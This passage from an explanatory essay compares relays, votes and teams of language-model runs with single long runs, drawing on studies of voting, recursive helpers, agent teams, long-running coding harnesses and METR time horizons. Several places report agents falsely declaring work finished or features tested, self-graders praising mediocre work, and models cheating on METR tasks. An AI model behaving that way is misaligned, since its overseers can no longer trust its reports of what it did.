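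In both tests, EleutherAI's worked examples showed GPT-3 the method. When EleutherAI tried word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored between 20.8 and 22.5 per cent with or without worked solutions, barely better than guessing. The main obstacle was working out which calculation each problem required, rather than doing the arithmetic, and the worked solutions skipped that step.

### How voting removes some errors and not others

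Small errors add up quickly over a long task. If each of 100 workers in a relay is right 99 per cent of the time, the whole relay is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

Suppose that three workers do each step independently and the relay passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. A step goes wrong only if at least two workers make a mistake, which happens about three times in 10,000. The relay of 100 steps then succeeds 97 per cent of the time. The same vote raises the success rate of the 1,024-step chain from one in 30,000 to about 74 per cent.

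The vote has to come after every step. If three relays each ran to the end and compared only their final answers, at least two would be right just 30 per cent of the time. One advantage of splitting work into small pieces is that a group can catch a mistake before anyone builds on it.

However, the calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently. Copies of one worker may all make the same mistake, for the same reason that reviewers in HCH can all miss the same flaw. If every copy gets the same 99 of the 100 steps right and the remaining step wrong, the average accuracy is still 99 per cent, but the relay always fails, even with a thousand votes per step.

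Voting can reduce accuracy, and adding more copies can reduce it further. If each copy has a 40 per cent chance of getting a step right and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three copies is right 35 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting in a very long relay. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

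A new worker made each move. It saw the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a two-sentence strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the worker moved that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it made the only legal move with a different disk. It wrote down its move and the resulting position for the next worker. Workers had to do almost no work to get oriented, because they didn't need to know anything else about the earlier moves.

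For every move, the system collected answers until one of them led all the others by k votes. If a worker is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With one error per thousand moves, a relay without voting has practically no chance of making a million correct moves. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes at each step raises the chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

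Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. With this setup, all 1,048,575 moves were correct. In their preliminary tests, more advanced reasoning models had not been accurate enough at single moves to justify their higher price.

Their theory also favours short shifts. If each worker makes m moves before the vote, and votes count together only if they match exactly, the expected cost grows in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a worker gets a move right. This ignores small changes in the lead required. When p is 99 per cent, shifts of 100 moves cost 2.7 times as much as shifts of one move, and shifts of 1,000 moves cost about 23,000 times as much. Longer shifts saved labour in the relay of note-readers, but they don't here because a worker who moves one disk has hardly anything to read.

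Shared errors were nearly a problem even here. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two independent runs never failed on the same move. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or misformatted answers were often a sign of confused reasoning, so the system discarded them instead of repairing them, which removed many of the double errors.

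The worst case was move 10,241, which took 18 votes. One peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, listed from bottom to top. Some workers mistook the 14 at the start of the list for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. One of them wrote 13 at the start of the list and another wrote it at the end, so the same misreading split the wrong votes between two answers. The right answer eventually won. Meyerson and colleagues suggested rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make shared errors less common. They also warned that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

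The researchers gave the workers the strategy and chose the size of each step, explaining that they wanted to test the execution of a plan separately from the insight needed to make one. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. The experiment therefore confirms on a large scale that unreliable workers can run a program reliably, a task that the clerks in the Turing-machine argument had to do without any mistakes.

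### How a long run is affected by its own mistakes

A single worker who stays with a task remembers its earlier work, including its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested how this affects language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

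If accuracy stayed the same from step to step, the length of task that a model completes half the time would be

ln 0.5 / ln p,

where p is the chance of getting one step right. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so a small improvement in each step makes a large difference to long tasks.

But accuracy fell over time. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding two numbers when they did either task alone. They had trouble keeping a running total, and they got worse at it as the turns went on.

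The length of the text could explain the decline, since models often do worse when they have more to read. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' previous answers and controlled how many were wrong. When all 99 previous answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more of those answers were wrong, the worse these models did. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, and another wrong answer is a plausible continuation of a long list of wrong answers.

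A relay of fresh workers avoids this because each new worker sees the current total but not the mistakes that led to it. The researchers tried something similar by showing a model only its last few turns, and it made correct updates for longer. This worked because the total contains everything needed for the next step. But a fresh worker can't repair a wrong total. If it receives 412 when the correct total is 421, it will add the next number correctly and still pass on a wrong answer.

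Short shifts do not have this advantage over every long-running worker. Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before each answer did as well at turn 100 when the history contained only wrong answers as when it contained only correct ones. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the system removed the reasoning from previous turns, so each turn was in effect a fairly fresh start.

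Voting helped much less here than in the Towers of Hanoi. For Google's Gemma3 12B, a majority vote at every turn added little, even when the votes together used as much text as one written-out answer. One likely reason is that all the voters read the same long history, so errors in it could mislead them all in the same way. The Towers of Hanoi workers saw only the current position, and they wrote out their reasoning before voting.

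The researchers also gave models many words at once and asked only for the final total. Models that had to answer immediately could not handle more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words at least 80 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. These were leading models in 2025, and the large gaps between them suggest that how long a task one run can complete depends heavily on the model.

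The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and all the facts. They also looked at records of failed runs on more realistic tasks and judged that between a fifth and a half of the failures, depending on the benchmark, involved something like this effect. They warned that deciding which steps in a run were mistakes is often a matter of opinion.

### Models that choose how to split a task

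In one small experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let the workers decide how to split the task. Some workers proposed ways to break a product into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined them. With enough votes, the group multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got 95 per cent of six-digit products right. But the training data for GPT-4.1 mini, the model used for the workers, must have included many examples of long multiplication, so the workers probably reused a known method instead of inventing one.

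Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave models far more freedom. The model receives a long text as a variable in a programming environment, along with basic information such as its length, and writes code to look at parts of it instead of reading it directly. The code can also call copies of the model on any part and store their replies. The variable works much like one of Ought's pointers, because the model can pass a million words to its copies without reading them itself.

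One test used questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but had no helpers, and 58.0 with helpers, which were copies of the smaller GPT-5 mini. When the helpers could have helpers of their own, three levels deep, the score rose to 76.0.

In other tests, much of the gain came from the code. On questions about 1,000 documents, far too much text for GPT-5 to read at once, it scored 88.0 with code alone and 91.3 with code and helpers. The arrangement is also only partly short-lived, because the model at the top keeps a record of its code and results until it has an answer.

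In these experiments the model chooses how to split the problem, so they come closer than the earlier ones to testing whether workers can find a method. The most informative results are for LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.2, under three conditions. It worked on its own, was free to split the problems as it liked, or was given hints about how to split them.

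| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Choosing its own splits | With hints about splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All subjects | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In chess and logic, the model found good ways to use its tools with almost no help. In mathematics and computer science, it did much worse using its own approach than answering the question directly. With hints, it did better than when it answered directly, even though the workers and tools were the same. On many of the problems, at least, the workers could already solve the pieces, but the top-level model had failed to give them the right ones. Researchers remove this difficulty when they write the method into the prompt.

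Models often recovered from a bad first attempt at splitting a task, but those that began with a good split did better overall. A worked example of splitting improved the first attempt, even if it came from an unrelated task. Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved its scores by a median of 28 per cent after the researchers trained it on 1,000 recordings of a much larger model at work. Like H′ in 2018, it learned how to split tasks from relatively few examples. But the examples came from a stronger model, so this doesn't show that a group can teach itself to split problems that none of its members can yet solve.

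Adding a second level of helpers sometimes made answers worse. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48.0 with one level and 26.0 with two on a test that required it to classify nearly every entry in a list. It often made syntax errors in its code, and with a second level the helpers made them too.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found similar results. One level of helpers improved accuracy on complex questions, but adding a second level lowered it. On simple searches, even one level made results worse because there was little to gain from splitting the work. In one case, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

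## Many model runs compared with one longer run or one stronger model

A group of model runs usually does more total work than a single run, and this extra labour may entirely explain a higher score. To separate the effect of labour from the effects of working time and ability, researchers have to allow both sides the same total amount of work, or at least record how much each side did. They usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. For a model, a longer working time means a longer sequence of tokens, each of which can depend on all the earlier ones.

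### Many attempts by a weaker model

The simplest way to add labour is to run a model on the same problem repeatedly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues reported in real software projects. One attempt by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, resolved 15.9 per cent of the issues. With 250 attempts at each issue, at least one attempt succeeded for 56 per cent. The best system of the time resolved 43 per cent in a single attempt. Enough attempts by a weaker model therefore overtook one attempt by a stronger system, though the budgets were far from equal.

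The gain is smaller than it would be if every issue were equally hard, because 250 attempts with a 15.9 per cent chance of success each would almost never all fail. Even with a 1 per cent chance per attempt, 250 attempts would include at least one success 92 per cent of the time, so for most of the unsolved issues the model's chance must have been lower still, or zero. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt often rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor again.

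These figures also apply only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. A computer can do this reliably for formal proofs. For most software, the available checks are tests that cover only some cases, and for many other tasks the checker is another language model. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines the strategy of drawing new solutions until one passes, and points out that imperfect checks also let wrong solutions through.

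A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and the checker passes every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. If the developer keeps the first answer that passes, it is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With a checker that passes one wrong answer in ten, a weak model that is right 10 per cent of the time ends up with a right answer 53 per cent of the time. On harder problems, where the model is right 1 per cent of the time, this falls to 9 per cent. More attempts do not raise either figure, because they only make it more likely that some answer passes. A stronger model that is right 60 per cent of the time does better than either figure with one unchecked attempt, and reaches 94 per cent with the same checker. Christiano's brute-force search for insights, with perhaps one useful worker in a million, would need a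 judge who almost never accepts a bad idea.

By 2026 developers were routinely using one run of a model to check another. While building applications with Claude, Anthropic found that a model grading its own work tended to praise it, even when the work was plainly mediocre. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was easier than making a model critical of its own work. Early versions of the evaluator still found real faults, judged them unimportant and approved the work. After Anthropic rewrote its instructions several times, the evaluator caught many more faults but still missed some in parts of the application it had not tested thoroughly.

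### Several short chains of reasoning or one long one

A developer with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long chain of reasoning, or for several shorter, independent chains followed by a vote. Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared the two in *The Sequential Edge*, using five open models on three difficult sets of reasoning problems. In their sequential version, the model could read its previous attempts at each step and improve on them. This version was more accurate than the vote in 95.6 per cent of the combinations they tried, by as much as 46.7 per cent.

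The running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues support the same conclusion, since voting gave weak results there. Voting also did worse than a larger model that answered without written reasoning, so on that task more parallel runs could not replace a longer run or a stronger model.

Other researchers found the reverse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared parallel chains with single chains that were made longer than they would naturally have been, using a budget of 16,000 tokens. It reports that the parallel chains were around 22 per cent more accurate than a chain forced to continue when it would have stopped, and around 47 per cent more accurate than a chain held to an exact length. Forcing a chain to continue could even make its answers worse.

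*ParaThinker* (2025) describes models that learn to reason along several paths at once and then write one answer from all of them. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a small model with a single path stopped improving beyond a budget of 32,000 tokens, while the version with several paths kept improving. Combining the paths also beat a majority vote by an average of 4.3 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 per cent for one with 7 billion.

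These results conflict less than they seem to, because the single chains were doing different things. A chain that revises a finished attempt has something new to work on, whereas one that has to continue past its own conclusion may only replace a right answer with a wrong one. The tasks also differ, since several chains can separately reach the short answer to a competition problem, but no worker can compute the total after turn 50 without the total after turn 49. And a small model that gains nothing from its 33,000th token seems to be limited by ability rather than time, so a worker's ability partly determines how much working time it can use.

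None of these parallel arrangements let one chain query another, so they are closer to Christiano's brute-force search than to a tree of workers who wait for replies. ParaThinker is the closest to amplification, because its final answer draws on all the paths and the model is trained to combine them.

### Teams of agents with the same budget as one

Agents are models that work in a loop, using tools such as a search engine and reacting to the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, keeping the instructions, tools and total token budget the same. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each member of a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

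They tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator handed out the work and checked what came back, much like a worker near the top of an HCH tree. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the task until they agreed. A hybrid team had both a coordinator and some discussion. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for three of the five arrangements.

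| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Office work | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study a company's official filings while another reads news about regulation and a third looks at the company's operations, and the coordinator combines their reports. An agent working alone took these tasks one at a time and made little progress on any before its budget ran out.

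In the Minecraft tasks, an agent had to make objects from materials in the right order. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. All four kinds of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

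The equal token budget makes the comparison fair, but HCH is supposed to have unlimited labour. With enough tokens, one member of the Minecraft team could have done the entire job, so the team's losses came from dividing the work under a fixed budget and do not show that teams can never do such tasks. The gain in financial analysis is better evidence about limits, because several agents sharing the work achieved more with the same amount of labour.

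Coordination took many extra turns. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for a team with a coordinator and 44.3 for a hybrid team. In one passage, Kim and colleagues present the ratios between these turn counts as differences in token budgets, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that every arrangement had the same number of tokens. They also estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns. They argue that once a team grows beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for its own reasoning.

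Adding more agents seems to help less when a single agent already performs well. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45 per cent, above which more agents tend to make results worse. The evidence for this figure is limited. Six sets of tasks cannot easily separate the effect of the success rate from that of task structure, because Minecraft planning is above the threshold but also has steps that depend on one another, while financial analysis is below it but also splits well. Office work is an exception to the threshold, since decentralised teams raised the score from 62.9 to 66.4 per cent. When Kim and colleagues corrected for the small number of task sets, the statistical term behind the threshold was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. However, the threshold gave the right prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set from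 software repair and command-line work.

If the pattern is real, the group's advantage over a single copy would shrink as iterated amplification improved the copies, at least on any fixed set of tasks. This need not stop the process, because the trainers can move on to harder questions that a single copy still usually gets wrong. But an early gain on easy questions would not reliably predict how much a later round will add.

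Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. Strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. This differs from the experiments with recursive language models, where how the top-level model split a problem was often the weak point. Dividing up a web search is probably much easier than dividing up a mathematical problem, so a weak coordinator does less damage.

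### Research teams that spend more

Developers who sell a product have less reason to compare systems on equal budgets. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts several subagents for different parts of it, and decides from their findings whether to start more. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, this system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent in Anthropic's internal evaluation. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed to find the answer.

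The team also used far more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic thought teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token count alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

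That is what we would expect if total labour were the main limit, and looking up hundreds of board members is as easy to divide as Cotra's search for a house. A single run can take in only a limited amount of text, so one agent cannot use the team's whole budget on a search of this size. Ability also mattered, since replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

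Anthropic had to teach the lead agent to delegate. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" without further details, one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on sources and clear boundaries. Writing and reading these instructions is another example of the orientation cost. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for such teams because it has fewer parts that agents can work on separately.

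*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a later study of web development, measured how token use changes with team size. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Total tokens kept rising as teams grew. Tokens per agent are not a very useful measure by themselves, since giving each agent less to do can lower them, and they don't measure the quality of the result.

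### Coding sessions that hand over to one another

A run of a language model has no memory apart from its text. If every session in a relay passed on everything it had read and written, nothing would be lost at the handover, unlike in a relay of people. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a large software project soon fills it. Each new session then has to start from a much shorter record.

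Anthropic's 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* addressed this problem. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that starts its sessions and gives it tools and instructions. A summary of the post, under the same title, lists earlier failures. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. In later sessions, agents saw that much of the project already existed and declared it finished. Agents also recorded features as complete without testing them the way a user would.

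Another summary, on the blog *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, describes the remedy. A first session writes a script that starts the application, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features. Every later session reads the progress file and the change history, builds one feature, tests it in a web browser and saves the result. It may change only the marks on the list that show which features work, so it cannot quietly drop a difficult requirement. The player who described Ought's programming relay made the most progress when someone had left a small, self-contained job, and the first session here prepares more than 200 such jobs.

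The most ambitious relay of this kind came in early 2026, when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The compiler also passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard collections.

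The agents had no coordinator and did not message one another. Whenever a session ended, a new one started with no memory of the project and chose its own next task. Its only information about earlier work came from files and tests.

| What earlier sessions left | What a new session could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Explanatory notes and progress files | How the project was organised and how far it had got |
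| Lists of failed approaches | What not to try again on a difficult bug |
| Small files that claimed a task | What the other agents were working on |
| Automatic tests | Which parts worked and which no longer did |
| The shared repository | The code itself, with a history of every change |

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because an agent that trusts a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He also made the tests quick to run and read. They printed only a few lines, put the reason for each error on the same line as the word ERROR, and could run on a sample of 1 or 10 per cent of the cases. Even so, new sessions spent significant time working out the state of the project. The average session read about a million tokens and wrote about 70,000, though much of the input was presumably the same text read repeatedly.

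The tests could expose the kind of hidden bug that stalled Ought's longest relay, whereas notes can include a false claim that the code works. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added a check that stopped agents from saving changes that broke existing features.

Sixteen agents were useful as long as there were many separate failures to fix. When they began to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 15 of the 16 added nothing. The agents needed a way to divide the task, and Carlini found one himself. He had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random few, so that each agent met different bugs in different files.

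Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but could not compile any large real project. In this case a stronger worker achieved what the weaker ones had not. Opus 4.6 also had limits. It could not write a generator that kept the 16-bit code for starting Linux on PC processors within the 32 kilobytes Linux allows, and the output took up more than 60. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other faults but only partly succeeded, because repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

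A C compiler is also a well-understood kind of program, with a published standard and large collections of tests. In a review published by Modular, a developer of Clang, another C compiler, called the result a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The sessions started with whatever the model had learned about compilers in training, which counts as ability here. The relay shows that short-lived workers can complete a very large job when they already know the subject and can test the result at any time. It is little evidence about Yudkowsky's workers, who would have to invent the subject first.

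As the models improved, their developers began to lengthen the sessions again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when, by its own estimate, it was close to the limit of its context window, so Anthropic regularly cleared the window and started a new session from written notes. Opus 4.5 no longer needed this and worked in one continuous session, with software summarising older parts of the conversation when it grew too long. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into single features, and the model then worked coherently on a music program for over two hours.

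The separate planner and evaluator remained useful for longer. In a test with Opus 4.5, a single agent built a program for making video games, but the game did not respond to the player. The full arrangement of planner, builder and evaluator produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator still helped with work at the edge of the builder's ability but was unnecessary for work the builder could already do reliably. These are a developer's accounts of its own products, based on a handful of projects. They suggest that how finely a task has to be split depends on the model doing it, so a comparison between many short runs and one long run may hold for only one generation of models.

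### How long a task one model can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how far a single agent can get by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is likely to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR has people work through tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and then fits a curve relating each model's success to how long the people took.

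A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew it would often be quicker.

METR leaves out tasks that are trivial to divide among independent workers. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. That knowledge is close to the "wide state" that one of Christiano's critics thought short-lived workers could not pass on.

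The length of such tasks that single models can complete has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

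The later figures are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, METR's range runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that its tasks cannot give reliable results above 16 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The estimates also depend on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a sound measurement.

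Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

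Longer horizons show that a single run in 2026 may complete a task that was too much for one run in 2024, and that the change came from better models. METR did not test a tree or relay of weaker models, so its results do not rule out that one could have done the same tasks.

METR has also tested how much models achieve with larger budgets. The task was to shorten the training time of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further improvement of one per cent, a figure it calls very uncertain. Six models then worked on the problem separately with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5's failure to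 improve the speed with $10,000 suggests that it lacked the ability. The better models were cheaper than people for small sums, but people became cheaper somewhere below $3,300. METR did not try organising the runs into a team.

Performance in everyday work may be growing more slowly than the horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026, uses OpenAI's figures for research tasks inside the company. In those figures, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

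METR's own update from the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers capabilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

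Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. The original reason for short shifts was the lack of long examples of human work. A developer who can check results automatically does not need those examples, because the model can learn long tasks by trial and error. Developers still lack both the examples and an automatic check for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to appear.
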